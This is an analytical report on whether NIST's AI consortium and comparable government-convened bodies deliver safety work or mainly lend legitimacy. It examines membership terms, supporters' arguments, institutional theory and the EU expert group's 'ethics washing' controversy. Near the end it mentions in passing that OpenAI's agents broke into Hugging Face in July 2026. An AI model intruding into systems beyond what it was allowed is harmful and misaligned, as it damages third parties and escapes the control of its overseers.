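# Do large government-convened AI consortia deliver safety work or only legitimacy?

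## What these consortia are and what their members agree to

Since 2023, governments have brought companies, universities and civil society groups together in large standing bodies to work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the largest American one, which opened in February 2024 with more than 200 members. Supporters argue that such a wide membership gives the government expertise and technical access it lacks. Critics argue that these bodies mainly produce a list of members, and that little of their work makes any AI system safer.

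The public record is so thin that both camps can read it their own way. When members first met in person, in December 2024, NIST's then director, Laurie Locascio, praised them for "selflessly working with one another and with the government", according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*. Eighteen months later, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that nobody outside could tell what the consortium had been doing, because NIST had shared no records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. This is slightly overstated, since NIST had published a short account of the December 2024 meeting, but that account listed the topics members presented and was much less detailed than minutes.

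### What counts as a government-convened consortium

NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods and technical standards and does not regulate AI developers. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that gave NIST a long list of AI safety tasks. Three days later, on 2 November, NIST announced the consortium in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The announcement, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), states that NIST wanted the members' resources and capabilities to help it meet the order's requirements.

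A "government-convened consortium" here means a standing body of outside organisations that a government agency creates, admits members to and directs. NIST founded its own consortium, chooses among the applicants, and decides which subjects the members work on. In May 2026, NIST renamed it from the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC) to the NIST AI Consortium. "The US consortium" refers to it under either name.

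In an industry-run body, companies hold those powers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and the firms fund it, decide who else may join and set its agenda. Government officials may attend as guests but cannot redirect the work.

A public comment process is a useful comparison because it resembles a consortium more than it seems to and costs much less. An agency publishes a draft, anyone may send remarks before a deadline, and the agency decides what to do with them. NIST opened one in November 2026 with *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for super intelligence, which NIST now writes instead of "AI", and "uplift" is the extra ability that a system gives its user for some task, usually a dangerous one.) Commenters sign no contract and do no joint research, and a private individual may take part on the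 same terms as Microsoft. If a consortium's members only comment on NIST drafts, it is unclear what the consortium adds to this process.

Readers most easily confuse the US consortium with the government's own testing unit, because NIST runs both and has renamed both. The testing unit began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the unit as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research on commercial systems.

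Anthropic's case shows how separate the two arrangements are. The company is on the inaugural list of consortium members (NIST, 2024). In 2024 it also signed its own memorandum, as did OpenAI, under which the testing centre would receive major new models before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later signed testing agreements too, and the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). The centre ran those evaluations under bilateral contracts, though they may have drawn on ideas from consortium members. Locascio hoped for such exchanges. At the launch she called the consortium a "critical pillar" of the institute that would connect its research and testing to the wider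 safety community (NIST, 2024). Still, the centre's evaluations are not evidence of the consortium's work unless someone can show a link between them.

Like NIST, the Department of Energy has an AI consortium. It established the consortium in February 2026 for its Genesis Mission, a programme to build a national AI platform for scientific research. Eleven partners have committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits to the mission, including $1 billion from Nvidia, according to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. Because none of this is cash, it probably costs the firms a good deal less than $2.4 billion. Even so, the Genesis consortium shows that how much members contribute depends on a consortium's purpose and contract, and very little on the fact that a government convened it.

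### Who joined

NIST accepted letters of interest from 2 November 2023 to 15 January 2024 and received more than 600, according to its consortium page. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) misprints the opening date as 2 November 2024. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo announced the consortium's launch on 8 February 2024, with more than 200 members. By its December 2024 meeting, it had more than 290.

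NIST took no new letters in between, so those 290 presumably all came from the original applicants. That would mean a little under half of the applicants got in. The figures don't show whether NIST turned the others away or they lost interest before signing.

The latest official figure is lower. When NIST announced the new name in May 2026, it described the consortium as having brought together "more than 280 organizations". Some members may have left, but it is equally possible that membership had not fallen. The sentence refers back to the founding and gives no date for the count, and "more than 280" would also be true of 291 members. The consortium grew by roughly 90 organisations in its first ten months, and NIST's published totals do not point to any growth from then until the spring of 2026, when applications reopened.

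The members are varied. The early entries on the alphabetical inaugural list include Adobe, Amazon and Apple, but also Bank of America, the Bank Policy Institute (a banking trade association), the technology institute of the AFL-CIO (the main American federation of trade unions), and Apollo Research (a small organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour). NIST noted at the launch that state and local governments also belong. Members differ enormously in staff and money, but a headcount includes Amazon and the Accel AI Institute as one member each.

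NIST estimates on its current joining page that the application form takes about five minutes. An applicant states the role it would play, its expertise, and the products, data or other technical capabilities it would use. NIST selects from complete applications on a first-come, first-served basis, which fills places but does nothing to balance the interests represented. It also screens every applicant before offering a contract. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, membership is open to foreign organisations but not to individuals. A member's contract must name each person who takes part on its behalf, even those who help only informally or briefly.

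### What members sign

Membership takes the form of a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. This is the standard contract under which an American federal laboratory does joint research with outsiders. NIST did not invent it for AI: the agency's list of active CRADA consortia includes groups on polymers for solar panels, on contactless fingerprint readers and on how the leads of cardiac pacemakers wear out. (An organisation that the law bars from signing a CRADA may get a separate agreement at NIST's discretion.)

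NIST drew up the general terms of the AI version in December 2023. Each member must pay $1,000 a year and make an intellectual contribution. Members do their share of the research on a "reasonable efforts" basis, receive no money from NIST, and can leave on 30 days' notice. Other clauses cover publication, national security, steering committees, amendments and public statements.

Taken individually, the membership terms are ordinary. The $1,000 annual fee is low even by NIST's standards. Another consortium that the agency opened in October 2023, on measurement for the construction industry, asks for at least $10,000 a year or an in-kind contribution of the same value. If 290 members each paid $1,000, the total would be $290,000 a year, which might cover a couple of staff and a conference. NIST must therefore have wanted the members' intellectual contribution rather than the fee. According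 to the 2023 notice, members might bring technical expertise in anything from red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) to psychometrics, or they might provide models, data, computing infrastructure, or rooms for researchers and workshops.

"Reasonable efforts" is a legal standard that requires a party to work sensibly and in good faith, but not to achieve a particular result. If a working group sets out to write a test for some dangerous capability and never finishes it, no member is in breach for that reason alone. NIST also limited its own commitment, telling applicants from the start that it could not promise to use what they submitted.

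NIST provides no money because members join through CRADAs. The federal statute behind these agreements (15 U.S.C. 3710a, which NIST cites as its authority in the 2023 notice) lets a laboratory supply staff, equipment and facilities to its partners, but not funds. Members therefore pay for their own people's time. This expense is negligible for a large company, but for a small charity it is probably the main cost of membership, well above the $1,000.

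None of these general terms obliges a developer to test a model, hand one over or delay a release. A critic will say that firms got their names on a government list for a small fee. A decent reply is that the light terms made the membership possible. A contract with deadlines and penalties would have deterred many of the universities and non-profits, and quite possibly the companies whose systems matter most, since joining was voluntary. Whether the bargain was good depends on what members then did to meet their promise of reasonable efforts.

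In 2024 the members worked in five groups, which covered managing the risks of generative AI, labelling and detecting AI-generated content, evaluating capabilities, red-teaming, and the safety and security of models. NIST set up six task groups when it reorganised the consortium in 2026, and expected work to resume "in earnest" that August.

### Legitimacy, and what would count as delivery

The complaint that a consortium delivers only legitimacy is ambiguous, because people accept decisions for more than one reason. In *Governing in Europe* (1999) and earlier work, the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two kinds of legitimacy. A decision has input legitimacy when people accept it because those affected had a say in it, and output legitimacy when they accept it because it solves the problem. A parliament that consults everyone and then passes a useless law has some input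 legitimacy but no output legitimacy, while a central bank that keeps prices stable behind closed doors has mostly output legitimacy.

The US consortium has a real but incomplete claim to input legitimacy. Its members include trade unions, universities and start-ups as well as the big developers, unlike those of the Frontier Model Forum. But most people affected by AI belong to no member organisation, individuals cannot join, and membership is limited to organisations that applied in time and that NIST admitted. Members may also attend meetings without having any influence, if none of their suggestions are adopted.

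Input legitimacy still has practical value, particularly for an agency like NIST. NIST cannot order developers to follow its guidelines, so the guidelines do good only if developers choose to follow them, and a firm that helped write a guideline is probably more willing to use it. Jacob Taylor, then a senior adviser at NIST, gave a related reason when the agency called for participants in 2023, saying that the technology was changing so fast that NIST needed constant contact with the people who work on it.

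So the accusation holds only if a consortium produces acceptance and no safety work. If it helps to produce tests that developers run and that catch real problems, the acceptance it also generates is a benefit. If it produces nothing of the kind, the acceptance may do harm, because legislators and the public could come to believe that somebody is already dealing with the risk. To tell these cases apart, one has to look at the consortium's output rather than count its members or ask whether they felt consulted.

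The yardstick for that is this report's own. Neither NIST nor its critics use it. It has five steps:

1. Members held a meeting.
2. The convening agency published a document.
3. Public records let an outsider trace the members' contribution to that document.
4. Developers or testers changed what they do.
5. Someone can enforce a duty.

If a working group on red-teaming meets several times and NIST later publishes a guide to the subject, the case reaches step 2, even if NIST staff wrote every word. It reaches step 3 if the first draft lacks a certain test, a member proposes it on the record, and the final version includes it. It reaches step 4 if a developer starts to run the test because of the guide. A developer that was running it anyway doesn't count, though outsiders would find this hard to establish. Step 5 requires a law, a licence or a contract under which a developer that skips the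 test faces a consequence. The CRADA is a contract, but the duties in its general terms concern fees and participation in research, so it does not meet step 5.

The steps do not always come in order. A voluntary guide can change how a whole industry works without becoming enforceable, and a legal duty can exist while everyone ignores it. Step 3, a traceable contribution, is evidence both that members had a say and that the consortium helped produce the output.

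NIST has no power to regulate and never claimed that the consortium would bind anyone. The 2023 notice lists nine tasks for the consortium, and seven of them call for guidance or guidelines of some kind. The other two are to make testing environments available and to study how people make sense of AI. Judged by its own aims, then, the consortium succeeds if it reaches step 4. Step 5 stays on the list because the lack of binding force is one of the critics' main complaints, and because other governments have tried to reach that step.

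Step 3 is hard for outsiders to verify. In 2023 NIST promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". The joining page, last updated in October 2026, has nearly the same sentence without those words, and NIST now promises members the complete list of activities, with their goals and outcomes. A real contribution could therefore leave no public trace. An outsider who finds no trace can conclude only that nobody has shown a contribution, and NIST is best placed to show one because it holds the records.

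## The case that broad membership improves safety work

Most of the people who have publicly defended the US consortium either run it or belong to it. Officials at NIST and the Department of Commerce made the case when they opened it, and NIST published statements of support from more than 120 members on its website in February 2024. Most of these statements say only that the members are honoured or thrilled to join and look forward to contributing. *Ohio State joins federal consortium advising on AI security* presented the university's selection as a tribute to its expertise. But some members gave reasons, and these and the officials' reasons form four independent arguments, about knowledge, uptake, speed and consent.

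### Knowledge of failures is scattered

A developer knows how its model did in its own tests but may not know what happens once a hospital connects the model to patient records. The hospital, in turn, may never hear from the patients whom the system misjudged, especially if they speak a language that nobody tested. An agency that writes guidance for both developers and hospitals needs to know about all of these failures but sees almost none of them first-hand. It therefore has to ask many kinds of organisation, because each sees different failures.

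The members' offers in 2024 fit this reasoning fairly well. Taraaz proposed to contribute multilingual testing and human rights assessments, SecureBio wanted to work on the misuse of AI for biological and similar weapons, and StateRAMP promised the perspective of state and local government. UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights organisation, asked for the communities that AI affects to be included in the discussions. Jeffrey Rhoads, vice president for research at the University of Notre Dame, wrote that neither technologists nor government agencies could measure AI risks alone.

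NIST (2023) took the same view when it called for members, saying it would "rely heavily" on industry and other interested parties to carry out the tasks in President Biden's executive order. Its deputy director, Craig Burkhardt, argued similarly in May 2026, under a different president, when he spoke of harnessing the wider community's capabilities.

The argument depends on NIST's staff lacking knowledge that members have and will share. It is plausible that the staff lack this knowledge. The Federation of American Scientists (2024), a science policy group that belongs to the consortium, joined four other organisations that April in a letter asking Congress to fund NIST's AI work in full. More than 80 organisations signed the letter, which suggests that at least NIST's supporters thought it needed the money. It is much less certain that members will share what they know. Records of how a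 product fails are commercially sensitive, and a promise to make reasonable efforts doesn't oblige members to share them. Charities and universities have less to lose by sharing what they know. The consortium therefore probably learns more about how AI fails in use than about what goes on inside the leading developers.

If broad membership improves safety work, NIST's final documents should include failures or tests that came from members and were missing from its first drafts. Imbue's experience shows how hard it is to trace a contribution that far. The company builds AI agents, which take actions for a user instead of only answering questions. When it joined, its head of policy, Matt Boulos, wrote that agents needed well-defined standards before companies built them, which was good early advice. None of the six task groups that NIST announced in May 2026 has agents as its declared subject,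 but the group on evaluation methods may take them up, or NIST may handle them outside the consortium. Imbue's advice could therefore have reached the right people anyway.

### Organisations use what they helped to write

Supporters also expect firms that help write guidance to use it. A firm whose engineers sat in a working group already understands the guidance and has had the chance to object. The drafters learn which recommendations no firm could carry out, and can fix or drop them before publication. The finished guidance should then be easier to follow, and the firm should have employees who want it followed.

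The supporters' main precedent is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide released in January 2023 for managing the dangers of AI systems. In Purdue University's *GRAIL joins new Department of Commerce consortium dedicated to AI safety*, Daniel Schiff, who co-directs an AI governance laboratory at Purdue, credited NIST with collaborating openly on the framework and balancing precision against users' practical needs. Preamble, which sells AI security products, said it took part in the initial drafting and described "compliance with these standards" as the way to a safer future.

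Other users of the framework support the argument less clearly. Workday, which makes HR software, described itself as one of the first companies to implement the framework but did not say it had helped write it. California's state security office planned to apply the framework to the state's own use of generative AI, and it didn't claim to have helped write it either. Both may have contributed without mentioning it. If they didn't, organisations also adopt NIST guidance for other reasons, such as NIST's reputation or the lack of anything better. Adam Gleave, who heads the research group FAR AI, noted in his statement that little guidance on AI safety existed.

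This argument holds only if participation causes adoption. A higher adoption rate among members than among other firms would not show this, because firms that care about safety are more likely both to join and to follow guidance. A better comparison would be with the more than 300 organisations that applied in 2023 and 2024 and did not get in, since they were also interested enough to write to NIST. If members used the consortium's guidance much more than these applicants did, participation would be the likely reason, unless NIST had picked the keenest applicants. NIST knows which organisations applied and could run the comparison.

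### One contract covers many questions

Suppose NIST wants to know whether a new watermark for AI-generated images survives cropping. Without a consortium, it must find experts, agree with each of their employers on who will own the results and who may publish them, and wait for lawyers to approve the terms. It must repeat this process for the next question. In a consortium, it settles these terms once. NIST's *A USAISI Workshop*, a November 2023 slide deck for prospective members, explains that every member signs the same agreement and that working groups then start on the research.

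NIST took this model from biology. The slides list four earlier NIST consortia, including Genome in a Bottle, which characterises human genomes in great detail for use as benchmarks. The purpose of such bodies, according to the slides, is to solve "pre-competitive challenges", meaning problems that rival firms all want solved and none needs to solve alone. Methods for measuring AI fit this description quite well, since every developer benefits from a test that others trust. But a developer's test results on its own unreleased model don't, because rivals would want to see them.

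A standing agreement is worth having only if NIST regularly has questions that take a contract to answer. NIST can collect comments on a draft through a public comment process, but it needs a contract when members share unpublished data or run an experiment together. So if the argument is correct, the consortium should produce joint experiments, and do so sooner than NIST could have arranged them one by one.

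The consortium's paperwork in 2026 does not look especially quick. Between the announcement in May and the planned restart in August, NIST sent every existing member an amendment to sign. According to NIST's instructions, a member that wants to add someone to its team needs another amendment, which NIST would issue only after the current round, and the new person cannot take part until NIST has returned the completed document. A company therefore could not lend NIST a virologist at short notice. Reorganisations are usually slow, though, and the consortium may have moved faster in 2024.

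### Consent matters where no statute compels

NIST's guidance is voluntary, so NIST has to persuade people who never attended a meeting to follow it, and supporters think a broad membership helps. A hospital that sees other hospitals on the member list may assume that somebody raised its concerns. A union may object less to guidance that other unions have examined. Bruce Reed, then White House deputy chief of staff, said at the launch that everyone had to be "rowing in the same direction", according to NIST's announcement. The law firm DLA Piper called for safety standards that were "broadly accepted". In *FAS joins US AI Safety Institute Research Consortium* (2024), Dan Correa, chief executive of the Federation of American Scientists, said that rigorous analysis of AI was essential for public trust.

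The strongest version of this argument is that legitimacy helps make safety work effective. Voluntary guidance reduces risk only where firms follow it, so its total effect depends on how much it reduces risk at each firm that follows it, multiplied by the share of firms that do. Suppose that a few experts write a strict guideline that would halve some risk at any firm using it, and 10 per cent of firms use it. The total risk falls by 5 per cent. A larger and more varied group writes a milder guideline that cuts the risk by only 30 per cent, but 60 per cent of firms use it because they regard it as fair. The total risk then falls by 18 per cent. The milder guideline would reduce total risk more than the strict one at any uptake above about 17 per cent. In this invented example, a critic who says that the consortium delivered "only" legitimacy overlooks that the guideline's perceived fairness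 led more firms to use it, which produced the larger fall in risk.

This is a good argument, and it shows that a body can improve safety without inventing new tests. But the calculation gives every firm equal weight as a source of risk. That is roughly right for harms such as biased hiring software, where thousands of employers each do a little damage, though it is badly wrong for dangers from the most capable models, which only a handful of companies build. If those companies ignore the guidance, approval from 280 other organisations does very little to reduce those dangers.

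In a July 2024 statement about the more widespread kind of risk, the Federation of American Scientists argued that the AI Safety Institute mattered most to businesses outside the technology sector that could not design their own tests, and that NIST reached them mainly through the consortium. Acceptance may well be what is missing for such businesses.

The argument also needs broad membership to create acceptance that would not otherwise exist, and the acceptance has to be of the guidance. Supporters often mean acceptance of AI itself. In the letter to Congress that it signed that July, the Federation predicted that giving companies of all sizes a voice would speed up the adoption of AI. Knexus, an AI company, hoped for "buy-in" for AI's capabilities, and Canva, which makes design software, hoped that its customers would embrace AI more confidently. Confidence in AI products benefits their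 makers whether or not the products are safe, but the public has a reason to feel more confident only if the guidance is sound and the makers follow it.

If organisations really consented to the guidance, they would act on it even when doing so went against their interests. Firms outside the consortium would adopt a recommended test, say they trusted it because of who helped write it, and sometimes delay a product because of the result. Groups that usually disagree, such as a trade union and a software lobby, would defend the same text, including the parts they had opposed.

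Supporters disagree about how long guidance should depend on consent. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade body and consortium member, wanted Congress to authorise the institute partly to pre-empt state laws that might bring heavy regulation and liability. The lack of binding law is thus partly something a member lobbied for. A September 2026 post from the Federation of American Scientists takes nearly the opposite view, that voluntary rules were never meant to be permanent. Broad consent is useful in the meantime if binding rules are coming, and it may help prepare them. But if a trade body can use the voluntary system to keep binding rules away, its contribution to safety has to be weighed against the laws it displaced.

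### What members promised and what they later reported

Nearly everything members said in February 2024 was about the future, so their statements are decent evidence of what they hoped for and offered, but not evidence that the work happened. LA Tech4Good, a non-profit that teaches data skills, hoped for something beyond "just talk". Civic Hacker, a small company, was unusually specific and promised staff, software, prototypes and memos.

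Accounts from after the launch are much rarer. According to NIST's summary of the December 2024 meeting, members presented a template for disclosing how an organisation manages the risks of generative AI, ideas for evaluating whether models help with chemical or biological weapons, and an assessment of safeguards against deliberate misuse. The work on weapons supports the argument that broad membership helps by bringing together scattered knowledge, since few organisations employ both biologists and AI testers. But NIST did not report who contributed what, or what anyone changed as a result.

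The most direct account from a participant comes from Borhane Blili-Hamelin, a consultant at BABL AI, which audits AI systems. *BABL AI Senior Consultant Borhane Blili-Hamelin Participates in NIST's AI Safety Institute Consortium Plenary* (Werner, 2024), a publicity post on the company's website, reports that he praised the consortium as a "persistent space" where outside organisations could work together on evaluation. This is consistent with the argument for a standing agreement. He also said that he was in awe of the staff and left feeling hopeful, but he named no test or document that the work had produced.

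Some members were also willing to lobby. *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress* (Gastfriend, 2024) lists Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Carnegie Mellon University among the signatories of the July letter. Jason Oxman, who heads the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association and consortium member, called both the institute and the consortium critical to joint research and to trust in AI. Lobbying takes more effort than providing a welcoming quotation, so it is slightly stronger evidence of support. But the signatories asked for a law to secure the institute. More than 60 organisations repeated that request in October, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's announcement, *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*, does not mention the consortium.

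NIST's decision in 2026 to revive its work with members on chemical and biological security is better evidence than any of this praise. Of the six task groups NIST set up that year, it described only this one as a restart of an earlier group. NIST was free to drop the subject, and presumably revived it because it had found the members' work useful.

Members may now find it hard to add to the public evidence about the consortium's work. The amended 2026 agreement gives them a fixed paragraph about the consortium and bars other public statements, except reposts of NIST's own announcements. Members must also send draft articles to NIST for clearance before publishing them. Their praise will therefore be weaker evidence than it was in 2024, and their silence will not show that they did nothing. The restriction also makes the supporters' case harder to prove, because a company that improved a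 NIST test would need NIST's permission to tell anyone how.

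## The case that large consortia mainly supply legitimacy

Few people have criticised the US consortium by name, even though its members are not free to describe their work. Most of the closest criticism is about something related, such as the government's testing unit, industry self-regulation, or an expert group that the European Commission set up in 2018. The strongest case against the consortium therefore has to draw on that criticism and on a theory of organisations that two sociologists published in 1977.

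### The few who name the consortium

Daniel Pereira, research director at OODA, which publishes analysis of technology and security, raised doubts just after the consortium launched in February 2024. In OODA Loop's *Will The AI Safety Institute*, he welcomed the range of members and praised the leadership, but was unsure whether having more than 200 members would help or hinder the work. He thought that each organisation's self-interest could lead it to pursue different goals. He also questioned whether the Department of Commerce had the capacity to manage AI while running the government's semiconductor programme. His questions were sensible, but he asked them before the members had done any work.

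Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, attacked the consortium from the opposite side. In a November 2024 letter, he asked the Department of Justice to investigate whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit, should have registered as a foreign agent. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), his evidence included the Centre's membership of the consortium and NIST's having cited it several times in guidance on the misuse of powerful models. The committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* quotes his April 2025 claim that the consortium's real aim was to let the Biden administration build a regulatory framework for policing speech.

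Cruz complains that the consortium had too much effect. If the Centre shaped NIST's guidance by being a member, the consortium delivered more than legitimacy, whether or not the guidance was good. But his evidence doesn't establish that membership gave the Centre this influence, because NIST can also cite research published by non-members.

### How a body can thrive without results

The theory that best supports the charge of empty legitimacy comes from *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), published almost half a century before the consortium was formed. The paper examined why organisations have formal structures, meaning departments, programmes and stated goals. The usual explanation was that these structures coordinate the work, yet researchers kept finding organisations where staff broke the rules, managers never carried out their decisions, and nobody seriously inspected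 the results.

Meyer and Rowan argued that people come to regard certain structures as the proper way to pursue a goal, and stop asking whether they work. They called these taken-for-granted beliefs "myths", though the beliefs may be true. Adopting the approved structure makes an organisation look responsible rather than negligent, which brings it money and protects it from blame. They gave the example of a company that commissions economic forecasts. Perhaps no one reads or believes the forecasts, but they reassure investors, and if the company's plans fail, the managers can show that they acted prudently.

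A structure that an organisation adopts to look legitimate may not fit its daily work, and close inspection would expose the mismatch. Organisations therefore keep the structure separate from the work, which Meyer and Rowan called "decoupling". They keep goals vague, leave the work to professionals and avoid measuring results. A hospital, for example, counts the patients it treats rather than the ones it cures. Instead of checking, everyone assumes that everyone else is competent and acting in good faith. The theory predicts that organisations that depend heavily on these assumptions will put on elaborate displays of confidence and satisfaction and try to minimise evaluation. Outsiders often accept credentials at face value because that is easier than inspecting the work.

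Meyer and Rowan expected organizations to adopt structures for legitimacy most often where output is hard to judge. It is very hard to tell whether an AI safety guideline prevented an accident, whereas anybody can inspect a car. Governments facing an alarming technology are under pressure to consult widely, and companies selling it are under pressure to look careful. A consortium with hundreds of members relieves both pressures as soon as it opens.

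The public record of the US consortium fits the predictions rather well. NIST published its members' warm statements at the launch but has never published an evaluation that would let outsiders judge their work. This is weak evidence, because every launch attracts congratulations and joint research under contract is often confidential for ordinary reasons. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether such organisations are effective overall. They thought that ceremonial confidence was "in no way fraudulent", because people who publicly commit themselves to a structure may then work hard out of public view to make it succeed. The theory therefore explains how a consortium could survive without delivering anything, but it doesn't show that this one has. If NIST regularly reported which proposals members made and which it adopted or rejected, that would be strong evidence against the ceremonial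 reading.

### What an insider saw in Brussels

The clearest inside account of a government-convened AI body disappointing its own members concerns the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group had 52 members and was asked to write ethics guidelines, which the Commission presented in April 2019. One member, the University of Mainz philosopher Thomas Metzinger, produced a set of slides in March 2019 titled *AI at the service of society*. Metzinger (2019) defined "ethics washing" as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. He counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, with only four philosophers among them.

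The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to draw up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, reports that the two held several workshops and proposed four: research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by face recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Industry representatives then pressed to have the term removed. The final text contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" and refers instead to "concerns" and "tensions" that users of AI should weigh up.

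Metzinger had lost the argument, so his account calls for a little caution. *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019) expresses the same disappointment, but Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, had helped Metzinger with some of the drafting and was on the losing side too. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC is a better witness, since she had not drafted the red lines. She told Klöver and Fanta that the head of Digitaleurope, a lobby group whose members include Google and Microsoft, had made sure the term was removed. The head of Digitaleurope declined to comment. Together, these accounts are decent evidence that industry members weakened the text.

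Metzinger's definition requires that they did so to delay regulation, which is harder to show. The group also had to recommend laws to the Commission, and in November 2018 it suspended discussion of those recommendations because it feared finishing the guidelines late. This gave companies that wanted to put off new laws some extra months, whether or not anyone had planned it. The EU passed a binding AI Act in 2024, so the delay was not permanent.

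Industry was not responsible for every deletion. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, such as systems too intelligent to control. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if it stayed, though the article quotes neither of them. EUobserver, a news site, later reported that Floridi, like many of the EU's expert advisers, had funding ties to big technology companies. The section was reduced to a footnote noting that many members considered such risks unrealistic. People can disagree about long-term risks in good faith, and any large group that wants all its members to sign a text is likely to cut whatever they disagree about most.

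Metzinger's verdict on the guidelines was also mixed. He found them lukewarm and deliberately vague, but in the extracts from his article in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls this "compromise of which I am not proud" the best text in the world on the subject. Some of its advice was quite concrete, such as assessing a system's effect on fundamental rights before developing it. But companies faced no penalty for ignoring it, and Metzinger wanted binding, enforceable rules. A government can also get credit for consulting experts and then ignore their advice. The next year, in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another ethicist from the group, criticised the Commission's plans for regulation and complained that it had not listened to its own experts.

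The European experts wrote their own text, so a determined member could hold it up. Under the American arrangement, NIST writes its own documents and can publish them without any member's consent.

The charge of ethics washing holds in the United States only if firms or officials have pointed to the consortium as a reason not to legislate. *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, comes close to showing this. It says that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Congress in 2023 that regulation was essential, and within fifteen months was lobbying against what the institute regards as a minor safety provision. Much of the industry also fought SB 1047, a California bill that would have required the largest developers to document and review their most advanced models, and the governor vetoed it. OpenAI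 had joined the consortium by then, so membership didn't commit a firm to supporting binding rules. But AI Now's account of the bill gives no example of a company citing the consortium as a reason to oppose it.

After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and dozens of other companies announced a voluntary safety alliance. J.B. Branch of the campaign group Public Citizen responded in *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can't Work* that such initiatives were no substitute for government action. Branch was criticizing an industry-run body, whereas NIST controls the consortium. That control answers the objection that companies are supervising themselves, but not the objection that they may ignore the results.

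### A badge that careless firms can also buy

Membership is evidence that a firm takes safety seriously only if careless firms find it harder to join than careful ones do. Joining these consortia is no harder for careless firms, because all members sign the same terms and none has to change a product. Customers may still mistake a company's name on a government list for an endorsement.

Some members used the launch to advertise themselves in statements that NIST published. Backpack Healthcare presented itself as the only company in the consortium devoted to children's mental health, and said that the consortium "recognizes our innovative AI initiatives". Altana, which maps supply chains, promoted its product as the only one of its kind. Amazon called its membership one of many steps it was taking to invest in responsible AI. A firm can benefit from the publicity and still do the consortium's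 work.

NIST could find out how often companies join only to be associated with safety. Each contract names the people who take part, so NIST knows whether a company sent engineers who build and test models or staff from its government affairs office. The new limits on publicity provide another check. If companies had joined mainly for the association, more of them should have left when NIST restricted them to a fixed paragraph about the consortium. This check is imperfect because even a fixed paragraph lets a company say that it is a member.

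### Who shapes the text, and how it gets softer

Paul Winfree, a budget official in the first Trump White House, made the most direct accusation of regulatory capture, which means steering public rules or guidance towards the interests of the firms they concern. In *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* (National Review, 2024), he objected that large technology companies were asking Congress to make the AI Safety Institute permanent, and he feared that they would use it to stifle competition. Winfree was writing about the institute rather than the consortium, and his main evidence was that the companies supported it. Their support doesn't establish capture, which requires that the public lose out, since a company may also support an agency whose tests it finds useful.

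A consortium could favour large firms even if nobody planned it. Amazon can assign several people to read drafts, attend meetings and propose wording, while a small charity may have only one to spare. NIST's staff will then hear about the large firms' problems more often and in more detail. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, examines industry interference and government complicity across AI policy as a whole. In the consortium, the sign of such influence would be that NIST accepts more edits from large companies than from charities, and that those edits reduce the companies' costs. Stricter wording could also be a sign, if only large firms could afford to comply with it.

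Guidance could also be softened even if every member had equal influence. If NIST wants to publish only what no member will oppose, the most reluctant member limits how strong the guidance can be, and adding members can lower that limit but never raise it. Successive drafts would probably turn requirements into suggestions and move disputes into footnotes, much as happened in Brussels. NIST doesn't need unanimity, so this argument works only if its staff seek it anyway, perhaps because voluntary guidance needs willing users.

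### The hours that convening takes

Organising consortium members takes up time that NIST staff could spend testing models. No well-known critic seems to have pressed this argument against the consortium, though Pereira's worry about the department's capacity comes close to it.

An example with invented figures shows how much work members would have to do to make up for the staff time a consortium takes. Suppose NIST staff hold a half-hour call with each of 280 members four times a year, which takes 560 hours. Suppose also that six task groups each meet for two hours a month, with four NIST staff at every meeting, and that each of them spends two hours preparing for every hour in the room. Preparation and attendance add 1,728 hours. The total is 2,288 hours a year, or roughly one and a quarter full-time jobs. The members would make up for this time if each did a little over eight hours a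 year of useful work that NIST would otherwise have had to do itself.

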